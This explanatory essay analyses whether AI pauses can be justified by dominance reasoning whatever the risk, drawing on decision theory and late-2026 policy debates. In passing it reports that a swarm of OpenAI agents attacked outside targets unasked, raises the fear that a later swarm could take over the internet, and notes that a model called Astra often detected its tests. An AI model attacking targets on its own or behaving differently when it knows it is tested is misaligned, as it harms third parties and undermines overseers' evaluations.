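# Arguments that an AI safety measure is warranted whatever the risk turns out to be

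## The argument and the terms it uses

An either-way argument is an argument that one action is right however an uncertainty resolves, so nobody needs a probability to act. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it goes like this. The AI systems companies are now building are either dangerous or safe. If they are dangerous, we should hold them back until somebody fixes them. If they are safe, we lose very little by holding them back while we check. So we can know that we should hold them back without knowing whether they are dangerous.

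The either-way argument is attractive because estimates of the danger vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several of them. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if someone builds AI able to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, gave an estimate of 20% the same year. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. If the either-way argument works, a legislator who believes the risk is 25% and one who believes it is one in a thousand can vote for the same measure without first agreeing on the risk.

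### The dispute in late 2026

The dispute over slowing AI development came to a head in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on computers by themselves) had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He asked for slower progress, with outside evaluators working inside the companies, but expressly not for a halt to training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued along similar lines six days earlier in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI chief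 scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his judgement that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend). In July, over 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had asked for less. They wanted the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down in case that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, wanted much more, telling The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* that regulation would not be enough and that the world needs an immediate and indefinite moratorium.

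Opponents responded just as quickly. President Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that winning the contest with China would itself help with the risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. It also reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down on their own if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop asking for permission. Thomas (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought coordination unnecessary because competition and the threat of lawsuits already give each company reason to be careful.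 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips that most of this work runs on, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

None of these statements is an either-way argument. Amodei's case rests on evidence that the danger has grown. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because people could learn little from the weak models of that time about making stronger ones safe. Sacks's advice to slow down is conditional on the models being frightening. Trump and Johnson think the danger is small and the drawbacks of delay are large. So the parties disagree about how dangerous the systems are and how great the drawbacks of slowing down would be. An either-way argument, if it succeeds, removes the need to settle the first disagreement but not the second. The terms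 below help explain why.

### Actions, states and outcomes

Suppose someone leaves her bicycle outside a library for the afternoon. Her possible *actions* are to lock it or leave it unlocked. The *states* are the ways the world might be that matter to her choice, which here are that a thief comes by or that none does. An *outcome* is what results from an action taken in a state, such as a stolen bicycle. A *decision table* has the actions as rows, the states as columns and the value of each outcome in the cells. In this example, keeping the bicycle is worth 100 to her, and locking it takes a minute, which she values at 1.

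| | A thief comes by | No thief comes by |
|---|---|---|
| Lock it | 99 | 99 |
| Leave it unlocked | 0 | 100 |

Locking is far better in the left column and slightly worse in the right, so she can't decide from the table without some idea of how common thieves are. With these numbers, she should lock the bicycle if the chance of a thief is above one in a hundred, and save herself the minute if it is below that. Now suppose the lock snaps shut by itself when she puts down the stand. She no longer loses a minute, the top row becomes 100 and 100, and she needs no opinion about thieves. This is a small, sound example of an either-way argument. It also shows why such an argument has to count the downsides of a precaution, since the loss of a single minute made her decision depend on the chance of a thief.

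Calling such a precaution right "whatever the outcome" is natural but ambiguous. The phrase can mean "whatever state we are in", which correctly describes the self-closing lock. It can also mean "whatever results from what we do", and on that reading one can argue for nearly anything, even that a cyclist should never lock her bicycle. The argument is that at five o'clock the bicycle will either be there or be gone. If it will be there, locking it wastes a minute, and if it will be gone, locking it still wastes a minute because she loses the bicycle anyway. Leaving it unlocked does save a minute in both cases, but the argument fails because whether the bicycle is there at five depends largely on whether she locks it.

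With AI, too, it is easy to confuse whether there is a catastrophe with whether the systems are dangerous. A dangerous system may never cause a catastrophe if its developers contain it for a year and repair it. Two governments may also go to war over control of a system that is safe in itself, causing a catastrophe that way.

### The premises

With the ambiguity out of the way, the argument needs three premises.

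1. The listed states are all the relevant ones.
2. In each of them the proposed action is at least as good as every alternative, and in some it is better.
3. Which state holds does not depend on the action.

Therefore the action is warranted at any odds.

The conclusion follows, since a row that is at least as high as its rivals in every column is also at least as high on average, however the columns are weighted. Anyone who rejects it must therefore deny a premise, and the bicycle example roughly illustrates each denial. The table may omit a state, such as one in which a library warden removes any bicycle chained to the railings. The lock may have a drawback after all, or there may be a better unlisted option, such as wheeling the bicycle inside. Or thieves may watch the street and come over only when they see an unlocked bicycle, in which case her choice partly determines which column she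 is in.

A small example can stand in for the whole AI policy debate. A company has finished training some systems more capable than anything on the market. They are either *dangerous as built* or *safe as built*, and the company does not know which. It can deploy them now or pause for a year, which here means holding back their release while people keep examining them. The cells below describe each outcome in words because numbers would be contentious.

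| | Dangerous as built | Safe as built |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | Dangerous systems go into general use | The benefits begin at once |
| Pause for a year | The company has a year to find and repair the fault | The same benefits begin a year late |

The words "as built" are there to satisfy the third premise. Training is over by the time anyone chooses between the two rows, so a decision to wait does not change what it produced. If the columns were "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", pausing would change how likely each one is, since that is the purpose of a pause.

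In the left column most people will prefer the pause, though even there it helps only if someone makes use of the year. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, *provided* that the companies spend it on alignment. In the right column the pause, as described, looks worse by one year of benefits. To rescue the second premise, a defender of the either-way argument would have to show that nothing is lost during that year, or that something else gained in the meantime makes up for the loss. Even the "next to nothing" lost in the informal version of the argument, like the minute spent on the lock, makes the conclusion depend on how likely the risk is.

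It also matters which pause is meant. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Luisa Rodriguez points out that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT. Yet governments could stop companies tomorrow from building anything more powerful while everyone kept using today's models. Such a halt to training is a different action from the one in the table. It would need different columns, because the more powerful systems do not exist yet and what they will be like may depend on how long their makers wait.

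Rodriguez also discusses two measures between deploying and pausing. Under a checkpoint rule, a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of capability must show that it can control the model before making it stronger. Under a speed limit, governments cap the computing power that goes into any single model and raise the cap slowly. Both bear on the second premise, which compares the pause with *every* alternative, not just immediate release. If tests could reliably tell safe systems from dangerous ones, a checkpoint would beat a fixed one-year pause in both columns, since a safe system would pass with hardly any delay (right column) and a dangerous one would be held back for as long as the repair took (left column). Rodriguez doubts that the tests are good enough. She says OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests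 proved little. That is a reason to prefer a plain pause to a checkpoint, but better tests would remove it.

### A case for stopping early

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that is a good example of reasoning from uncertainty to restraint. The institute regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit is strict even for 2025, since training the Chinese model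 DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

Scher and colleagues think that the developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but they do not ask the reader to agree. They say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that even this is unacceptable. They compare this with other fields, such as nuclear power, where people routinely take stringent measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

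Scher and colleagues' argument for a halt depends on how large the risk is. They do not claim that a halt is at least as good as the alternative in every state, and they list its drawbacks: beneficial uses of AI forgone, the American lead given up, losses to industry and financial markets, secrets that might leak during inspections, and some added danger of authoritarian rule. They accept these because they judge racing ahead to be worse, and that judgement takes into account both the size of the possible loss and its probability. A reader who put the chance of extinction at one in a million would have to weigh the options again. She might still favour a halt, given what is at stake, but the draft's 10% would no longer be her reason. An opinion piece that Common Dreams published in October 2026 also argues from a probability. Its author starts from Amodei's own figure of 25% and asks Congress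 to hold up Anthropic's sale of shares to the public until there is a licensing law.

Scher and colleagues want a halt because it would change the odds, by giving researchers time to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence, so their argument doesn't rely on the premise that the action leaves the odds unchanged either. They also hold that a halt would not change the odds if only the cautious stopped. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

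They come closest to an either-way argument when they say that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, the misuse of powerful systems and instability between countries, so people who do not worry about misaligned AI may support it too. The same action would then help in several possible states of the world, but something goes wrong in all of them. An either-way argument would also have to cover the state in which AI turns out well without a halt.

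The limits on training show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, so they set it low. Their reasoning resembles the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a grave harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. It requires only that one mistake be much worse than the other, not that the lesser mistake be harmless. If runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations are safe, the low limit deprives people of whatever those runs would have produced.

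## One action that is best in every state

Scher and colleagues need a probability because they grant that a halt has drawbacks. They would not need one to justify a precaution with no drawbacks, and decision theory explains why. Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value of the outcome when someone takes action *a* in state *s*. Action *a* *weakly dominates* action *b* if *u*(*a*, *s*) is at least as high as *u*(*b*, *s*) in every state and higher in at least one. It *strictly dominates* *b* if *u*(*a*, *s*) is higher than *u*(*b*, *s*) in every state. The bicycle lock that snaps shut by itself is a case of weak dominance, since locking and not locking are equally good when no thief passes.

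The dominating action is preferable because it has no disadvantage compared with the other and at least one advantage, as Gustafsson (2022) puts it in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. This reasoning doesn't use probabilities, and Gustafsson applies it to people who have none.

### Savage's businessman

The best-known statement of the idea is in the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, in a section that a later anthology reprints as *The sure-thing principle* (2012). A businessman is thinking of buying a property, and he believes that the outcome of the coming presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. So he should buy, although he does not know who will win. Under the general *sure-thing principle*, someone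 who would choose an action if an event held, and also if it did not, should choose it without knowing which. Savage knew of hardly any other principle of decision that "finds such ready acceptance", but he also thought it "all too seldom" that anyone can settle a decision this way, a remark that Pearl quotes in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016).

Savage did not make the principle an axiom of his theory. To say what the businessman would do *if he knew* something, he would have needed further axioms about knowledge and possibility, so he used the story as a loose motivation for formal postulates that avoid those concepts. Under his second postulate, P2, if two actions have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the preference between them should depend only on their consequences if it does occur. For example, suppose someone prefers a day at the coast to a day in the hills,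 and rain would keep her at home whichever she chose. She should still prefer the coast if rain would instead send her to the cinema whichever she chose.

P2 requires more than the story does, as Liu (2017) proves in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* with a small example, restated here with drinks. A host will toss a coin to decide whether to serve tea or coffee. His guest is bringing the cake and wants above all to know in advance which it will be, so she would rather have either drink for certain than let the coin decide. She therefore wants heads to mean tea if tails means tea, and coffee if tails means coffee. This violates P2, because her preference about heads depends on what happens on tails. It does not violate the sure-thing principle as Liu formalises it. That principle does not apply here, because there is no drink she prefers on heads *regardless* of what tails brings.

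Savage also used the businessman to support another postulate, P3, which is roughly that if one outcome is better than another, it is also better to get it in any given event, provided the event is possible. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, formalise the case-by-case reasoning differently and show that P2 and P3 are each equivalent to a dominance condition and that neither implies the other. The condition equivalent to P3 is essentially the dominance defined above, in which anyone who knew the column would know exactly what each action leads to. The condition equivalent to P2 also covers cases where some uncertainty would remain, as when the businessman knows who has won but not what will happen to interest rates. An either-way argument with a definite outcome in every cell needs only P3. This helps its defenders, because many theorists regard P2 as contentious,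 whereas hardly anybody disputes dominance.

### Why the odds drop out

For someone who ranks actions by expected value, the result takes two lines. The expected value (EV) of an action is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the value of the action in it. If the probability *P*(*s*) of each state is the same whichever action she takes, she can subtract one sum from the other:

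EV(*a*) − EV(*b*) = Σ *P*(*s*) [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)]

When *a* dominates *b*, every bracket is zero or more. Probabilities are never negative, so the total is also zero or more, and *a* is at least as good as *b* whatever the probabilities are. If some state with a positive probability has a positive bracket, *a* is better. Someone with no opinion about the odds can therefore be sure that *a* is at least as good as *b* under any opinion she might form. Pearl likewise derives the principle by giving each state the same weight under both actions. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had limited the principle to states that are independent of the choice in every sense. Pearl thinks this is too strict and excludes only states that the choice itself influences.

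Comparing two actions state by state works even when neither has an expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. When the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* dollars if *n* is odd and pays that amount if *n* is even. The payoffs multiplied by their probabilities form the series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on, which can add up to any number depending on the order of the terms, so the game has no expected value. The Altadena game is the same except that every result is a dollar better for the player. It has no expected value either, yet it is surely the better game. The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed ranking actions by the sum of the differences, as in the formula above, and here that sum is exactly one dollar.

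### A pause that costs nothing

The company in the earlier example has trained some powerful systems and does not know whether they are dangerous as built. Suppose that releasing sound systems is worth 10 and releasing dangerous ones is worth −100. If the systems are dangerous, a year's pause gives the company an even chance of finding and repairing the fault, so pausing is worth the average of 10 and −100, or −45, in the left column. Suppose also, for now, that the delay itself does not reduce the value of a release. All these numbers are illustrative.

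| | Dangerous as built | Safe as built |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | 10 |
| Pause for a year | −45 | 10 |

If the probability of danger is *p*, deploying has an expected value of 10 − 110*p* and pausing has one of 10 − 55*p*. Pausing is better by 55*p*, which is positive for any *p* above zero. A legislator who puts the risk at 25% expects a gain of 13.75 from pausing, and one who puts it at 0.1% expects 0.055, so both vote for the pause. But the first legislator's expected gain is 250 times the second's, so they may disagree once pausing has any drawback.

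The argument requires some chance that the company can repair the system during the year, but the chance need not be even. If it is *r*, the pause gains 110*rp*, which is positive whenever *r* and *p* are. One can also remove *r* from the cells by splitting the left column into systems that the company could repair within a year and systems that it could not. Pausing is better by 110 for the first group and makes no difference for the second.

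### What the table leaves open

Pausing does better in only one column of this table. If *p* is zero, the gain is also zero, and pausing is no better than deploying. Decision theorists call an event *null* for a person who is certain that it will not occur. Under Baccelli and Hartmann's condition, the dominating action is strictly preferable only if it does better in some event that is not null. President Trump has remarked that critics bring up things that won't happen. If he meant this literally, the danger is null for him, and the argument gives him no reason for or against pausing. Persuading him would require strict dominance, where pausing is better in every state. This would hold if, for instance, engineers used the pause to improve even a safe system by more than was lost through the delay.

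A more serious limit is that the table has only two rows. Suppose the company had a third option, to pause and pay outside experts to look for the fault. This would make a repair much more likely, but the company would have to pay the experts' fees, worth 2, even if there were no fault to find.

| | Dangerous as built | Safe as built |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | 10 |
| Pause for a year | −45 | 10 |
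| Pause and hire experts | −10 | 8 |

The plain pause still dominates deploying now, but that no longer means the company should choose it. Hiring the experts gains 35 over the plain pause in the left column and loses 2 in the right, an expected gain of 37*p* − 2, which is positive if *p* is above about 5.4%. The legislator who puts the risk at 25% should therefore want the experts, and the one who puts it at one in a thousand should want the plain pause, so their disagreement about the risk matters again. If the experts worked for nothing, hiring them would dominate the plain pause, and nobody should choose the plain pause unless they were certain that the systems were safe.

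If a measure dominates doing nothing, then doing nothing is a mistake, given some chance of danger. But the measure is not necessarily the right one, since another measure may also dominate doing nothing, and one may be better in some states and the other in others.

The reasoning also takes the cells as given. The two 10s in the right column amount to a judgement that a year without the benefits does not matter. The arithmetic is the same whether somebody reached that judgement after looking hard for losses or thought only about accidents while filling in the table. If the cells leave out something people care about, dominance can show only that pausing is at least as good *in the respects counted*.

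### Choices that break the sure-thing principle

Many people make choices that conflict with P2, and someone might try to reject the either-way argument by siding with them. The economist Maurice Allais found the most famous conflict in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

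| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because they would hate to end up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain. They also prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. But lotteries 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 35–100, and so do lotteries 3 and 4. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so P2 requires the same preference in both. In a 1974 experiment on a problem of this kind, 17 of 29 subjects had Allais's pattern of preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017).

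Daniel Ellsberg described a second conflict with P2 in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win a prize if a ball drawn from the urn is red than if it is black, because they know how many balls are red. Yet most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow. In each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so P2 again requires people to ignore yellow and choose consistently between red and black.

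None of these choices violates dominance. Lottery 2 is better than lottery 1 on ticket 1 and worse on tickets 2–34, and lottery 4 differs from lottery 3 in the same way. A bet on red wins only if the ball is red, and a bet on black only if it is black. In every pair, people give up something in one state to gain something in another, and the dispute is about how they should weigh the two. A pause with no downside in any state doesn't require this tradeoff.

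Theories that allow these choices support this. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to worse possibilities and replaces P2 with a strictly weaker axiom. A large family of rival theories drops P2 but keeps *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one action is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level. An action that is at least as good in every state passes that test, provided that each state is as likely under one action as under the other. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that two well-known models that allow Ellsberg's choices, one of which uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one, still rank a dominating action at least as high as the action it dominates, though not always higher.

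Defenders of P2 often reply that Allais has misdescribed the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, which makes it worse than merely winning nothing, and counting that regret as part of the outcome removes the conflict with P2. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could excuse any violation of any principle of rationality in the same way.

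### Doubts about dominance itself

The guest with the cake violates dominance as well as P2. Suppose she likes tea at least as much as coffee. Then "tea on heads, coffee on tails" is at least as good as "coffee for certain" in both columns, but she ranks it lower. She hardly seems irrational, because she values knowing in advance which drink will be served, and neither column includes that.

A similar objection, based on fairness, goes back to the economist Peter Diamond. Two patients need the same kidney and have equal claims to it. A doctor can give it to the first patient or toss a coin. If all that matters is who lives, the two options are equally good whether the coin lands heads or tails, so even a tiny bonus for skipping the toss makes skipping it dominant. Many people would toss the coin anyway. Some conclude that the dominance principle is false. Others reply that receiving a kidney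 after a fair toss is a different and better outcome, so the principle holds once the table's cells are corrected. On either view, a doctor who relied on a table that omitted fairness would choose badly.

Someone who has no probabilities at all faces another difficulty. Gustafsson considers three actions in three states, about whose chances nothing is known.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
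| Action 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Actions 1 and 2 each have the same outcome in state 2 as in state 3, so those two states can be merged when comparing them. Action 1 then yields 2 and 1, while action 2 yields 1 and 2. These are mirror images, so the two actions seem equally good. Actions 2 and 3 are also mirror images if one swaps states 1 and 3. It seems to follow that actions 1 and 3 are equally good, but action 3 dominates action 1. One could resolve the conflict by giving up the claim that a weakly dominating action is always better. That claim already fails under maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which ranks actions 1 and 3 equally because both have a worst outcome of 1. Gustafsson keeps dominance and gives up the assumption that splitting one state into two makes no difference. That seems to give up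 less, since action 3 is better than action 1 in state 2 and no worse in the other states.

Infinite cases put even strict dominance in doubt. Suppose a spinner can stop at any point on a circle, and consider a fixed rotation through an irrational fraction of a turn. Repeating the rotation in either direction never leads back to the same point. One can therefore sort the points into families linked by the rotation, choose a starting point in each family, and number every point by how many rotations it lies from the start, counting backward rotations as negative. One bet pays this number in dollars. A second bet pays what the first would pay one rotation further on, which is a dollar more at every point. The second bet strictly dominates the first, although they differ only by a rotation of the circle, and anyone who thinks that this difference cannot matter has to weaken dominance. A forum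 post, *Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima*, discusses the related result that, when actions can have infinitely many different outcomes, Savage's axioms permit indifference between an action and one that is better throughout an event of positive probability. This cannot happen with finitely many outcomes, so it cannot happen in a table with four cells.

Outcomes that nobody can rank are a more practical worry. Suppose that a woman cannot rank a family photograph album against her grandmother's ring, and that adding a dollar to either would not make it better than the other. A coin toss decided which item went into which of two closed boxes, and a dollar lies on top of the left box. She can't say that the left box is better in either state, since an album with a dollar is not better than a ring, and a ring with a dollar is not better than an album. If she may take any box that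 is not worse in any state, she may take the right one. But by the reasoning behind stochastic dominance she should take the left, because it offers the same chances of the same two things, plus a dollar. Philosophers call this problem *opaque sweetening*, and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) discusses it.

The table for the pause can have the same problem. A year's earlier access to new medicines and a year's more public debate about how to use AI may be as hard to rank as the album and the ring. Someone who can't rank them can say that pausing is *not worse* than deploying if the systems are safe, but the derivation needs it to be *at least as good*. She also can't do the subtraction in the derivation, because she has no numbers for the two outcomes.

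## When the action changes the odds

The formula that made the odds drop out gives each state the same probability whichever action someone takes, a condition called *independence*. Without it, an action can be better in every column of a table and still be a terrible choice. Nate Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, illustrates this with his own decision to give up smoking. He most wanted to smoke and stay healthy, and next to give up and stay healthy. Smoking and getting cancer would be far worse, and giving up and getting cancer anyway would be worst of all. The numbers below are illustrative, but the ranking is his.

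| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Give up | −92 | 8 |

Charlow then sets out an argument that he should have carried on:

1. If I get cancer, it is better to smoke.
2. If I don't get cancer, it is better to smoke.
3. So, if I get cancer or I don't, it is better to smoke.
4. So it is better to smoke.

Premise 1 sounds odd but is true on a natural reading. If we take it for granted that he will get cancer, he would rather have had the pleasure of smoking. Premise 2 is true because smoking and staying healthy is his favourite outcome, and line 3 just summarises the two columns. He must either get cancer or not, so line 4 seems to follow by *modus ponens*, the rule that we can infer *q* from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*, but line 4 is false.

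It is false because smoking causes cancer. Suppose he has a 15% chance of cancer if he smokes and a 1% chance if he gives up. Smoking then has an expected value of 0.15 × (−90) + 0.85 × 10 = −5, and giving up has one of 0.01 × (−92) + 0.99 × 8 = 7. In general, if *P*<sub>*a*</sub>(*s*) is the probability of state *s* when someone takes action *a*, the difference between two actions has two parts:

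EV(*a*) − EV(*b*) = Σ *P*<sub>*b*</sub>(*s*) [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] + Σ [*P*<sub>*a*</sub>(*s*) − *P*<sub>*b*</sub>(*s*)] *u*(*a*, *s*)

The first sum is the gain within the columns, which cannot be negative under dominance. Dominance does not limit the second sum, which is the effect of moving probability from one column to another. Under independence the action moves no probability, so the second sum is zero. For the smoker, the first sum is 2 and the second is −14.

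Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) describes a government deciding whether to keep paying for nuclear arms. If war is coming, disarming is better because conquest is less bad than annihilation. If peace is coming, disarming is also better because it saves money. So the government should apparently disarm whatever the chance of war. There may be good arguments for disarmament, but this one leaves out the possibility that the weapons deter an attack.

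James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), describes a driver who parks in a rough neighbourhood, where a man offers to "protect" her car for $10. People who refuse always come back to a smashed windscreen, which costs $400 to replace, and people who pay do not. Whether she finds the windscreen smashed or whole, she would rather still have her $10. But she should pay, because she is choosing between losing $10 and losing $400.

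### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Everybody agrees that the smoker's conclusion is false, but philosophers disagree about which step is wrong. John Cantwell (2006) considers Robert Stalnaker's theory, on which "the value if I smoke" depends on what happens in the possible situations where he smokes that are most like the actual one. He gets cancer in some of them, which on this theory is a reason to call the first two premises false. Charlow objects that both premises are obviously true on a plain reading. But Cantwell and Charlow agree that bad dominance arguments fail because they lack independence.

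Justin Bledin offers another proposal, based on how the word "better" works. Suppose that a football match will probably be called off if it rains and will probably be called off if it doesn't. Then it will probably be called off. Whatever is likely given each of several possibilities, one of which must hold, is likely outright. The smoker example shows that an action can be better given each possibility without being better outright, so Bledin's logic does not allow dropping the "if" from line 3. Charlow replies that this logic also blocks sound dominance arguments, since they too end in "it is better to".

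Charlow wants a principle that permits the sound arguments. He distinguishes two ways of accepting a statement about a decision. A person can accept line 3 in a minimal sense because it fits the table. She can accept it *reasonably* only if the table properly represents her decision, which it doesn't if the chance of a column depends on the choice of row. Modus ponens is safe for statements people reasonably accept. So if an action is better given each state, and the decision problem is well formed, the action is better. Savage's businessman may use this principle, provided that his buying a property does not sway the election, but the smoker may not, because the choice to smoke changes the odds.

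In Pearl's causal version of the condition, an action that makes a result more likely in every subpopulation also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. Smoking changes these sizes because it moves people from the group who stay healthy into the group who get cancer.

The condition concerns causes because an action can be evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about. Suppose a drug helps patients with mild and severe cases alike, but doctors give it mostly to severe cases, so patients who take it die more often overall. Taking the drug is then evidence of severe illness but does not cause it, and a patient should still take it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished two versions of the sure-thing principle, one for states the action does not affect and one for states it gives no evidence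 about. Jeffrey had weighted each outcome by the probability of the state given the action, so that he could handle cases like the smoker's without using the idea of causation. Skyrms (1990) says in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that this method does not always identify the best choice. In that problem, someone can take a closed box alone or together with $1,000, and a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the box if he expected her to take it alone. If he is right 99% of the time, Jeffrey's formula gives $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking the $1,000 as well, although the second choice always adds $1,000 to whatever the box contains. Skyrms says that Savage's formula, which uses the unconditional probabilities of states outside the agent's causal influence, gives the right answer. Some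 philosophers still defend taking only the closed box.

Like taking the drug, a pause can be bad news. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. An outsider who heard about the pause had reason to think the model was more dangerous than she had assumed. But this was no reason for OpenAI not to pause, because pausing did not make Astra good at hacking.

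### Two tables for the same pause

In the running example, pausing did not lower the company's payoff. Suppose instead that a year's delay lowers it by 2 whatever else happens, and that someone labels the table's columns by whether the event they fear occurs.

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | 10 |
| Pause for a year | −102 | 8 |

Deploying is better by 2 in each column, so it strictly dominates. That isn't enough to justify deploying, because the same reasoning would rule out ever pausing, however dangerous the systems were, and would rule out fitting smoke alarms. Pausing loses 2 in both columns but improves the chance of ending up in the right-hand one, as the driver's $10 does.

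The columns now show what the systems are like when training ends. If the systems are dangerous, a year's pause still halves the chance of a catastrophe, so the value of pausing in the left column is the average of −102 and 8, or −47.

| | Dangerous as built | Safe as built |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | −100 | 10 |
| Pause for a year | −47 | 8 |

Neither row dominates, because pausing gains 53 relative to deploying if the systems are dangerous and loses 2 if they are safe. The company therefore needs a probability after all. If the chance of danger is 20%, the expected value is −12 for deploying and −3 for pausing. Pausing is better if that chance is above about 3.6%.

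The first table gives the same answers if each row uses its own probability. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the company deploys and 10% if it pauses, which again gives −12 for deploying and −3 for pausing. So the entries in the first table are correct, and the mistake is to compare its rows one column at a time.

### How a pause might raise the risk

The 8 in the second table is correct only if nothing goes wrong elsewhere while the company waits. *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous but could not agree that a pause would help. One worry was that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, and will lose their lead for nothing if the others keep going. Less careful companies may then build the most powerful systems. Even a careful company may loosen its standards under competitive pressure. Rodriguez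 points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

Another worry is *compute overhang*, the buildup of unused computing power during a pause. Chips keep getting faster and cheaper, so when the pause ends, companies can use all the accumulated capacity at once. AI may then improve in one jump instead of in steps small enough for engineers to find and correct mistakes. A pause in one country could also lead companies and researchers to move to another, where the authorities may be less able or willing to supervise them.

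Some people also worry that if a pause comes early and no danger appears, the public may turn against later safety measures. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* lists this among the reasons people give for waiting to pause, but treats those reasons as doubtful.

Suppose that for one of these reasons a pause brought a 15% chance of catastrophe even if the company's own systems were safe. Pausing would then be worth 0.15 × (−102) + 0.85 × 8 = −8.5 in the right column. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected value of pausing would fall from −3 to −16.2, below the −12 for deploying. The two options would have equal expected value if the pause brought a chance of about 10% instead of 15%. This calculation assumes that deploying keeps the rival from causing a catastrophe, which is open to doubt. If the rival is equally dangerous whether or not the company pauses, its danger is no reason to deploy.

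Adding the rival's character to the columns of the table makes the states independent of the company's choice again, because the company doesn't control whether a rival is careless and would take the lead if it could. There are then four states, since the company's systems are dangerous or safe and the rival is careless or careful. If the systems are safe and the rival is careless, pausing may be far worse than deploying. So even if the delay itself did no harm, pausing would no longer dominate.

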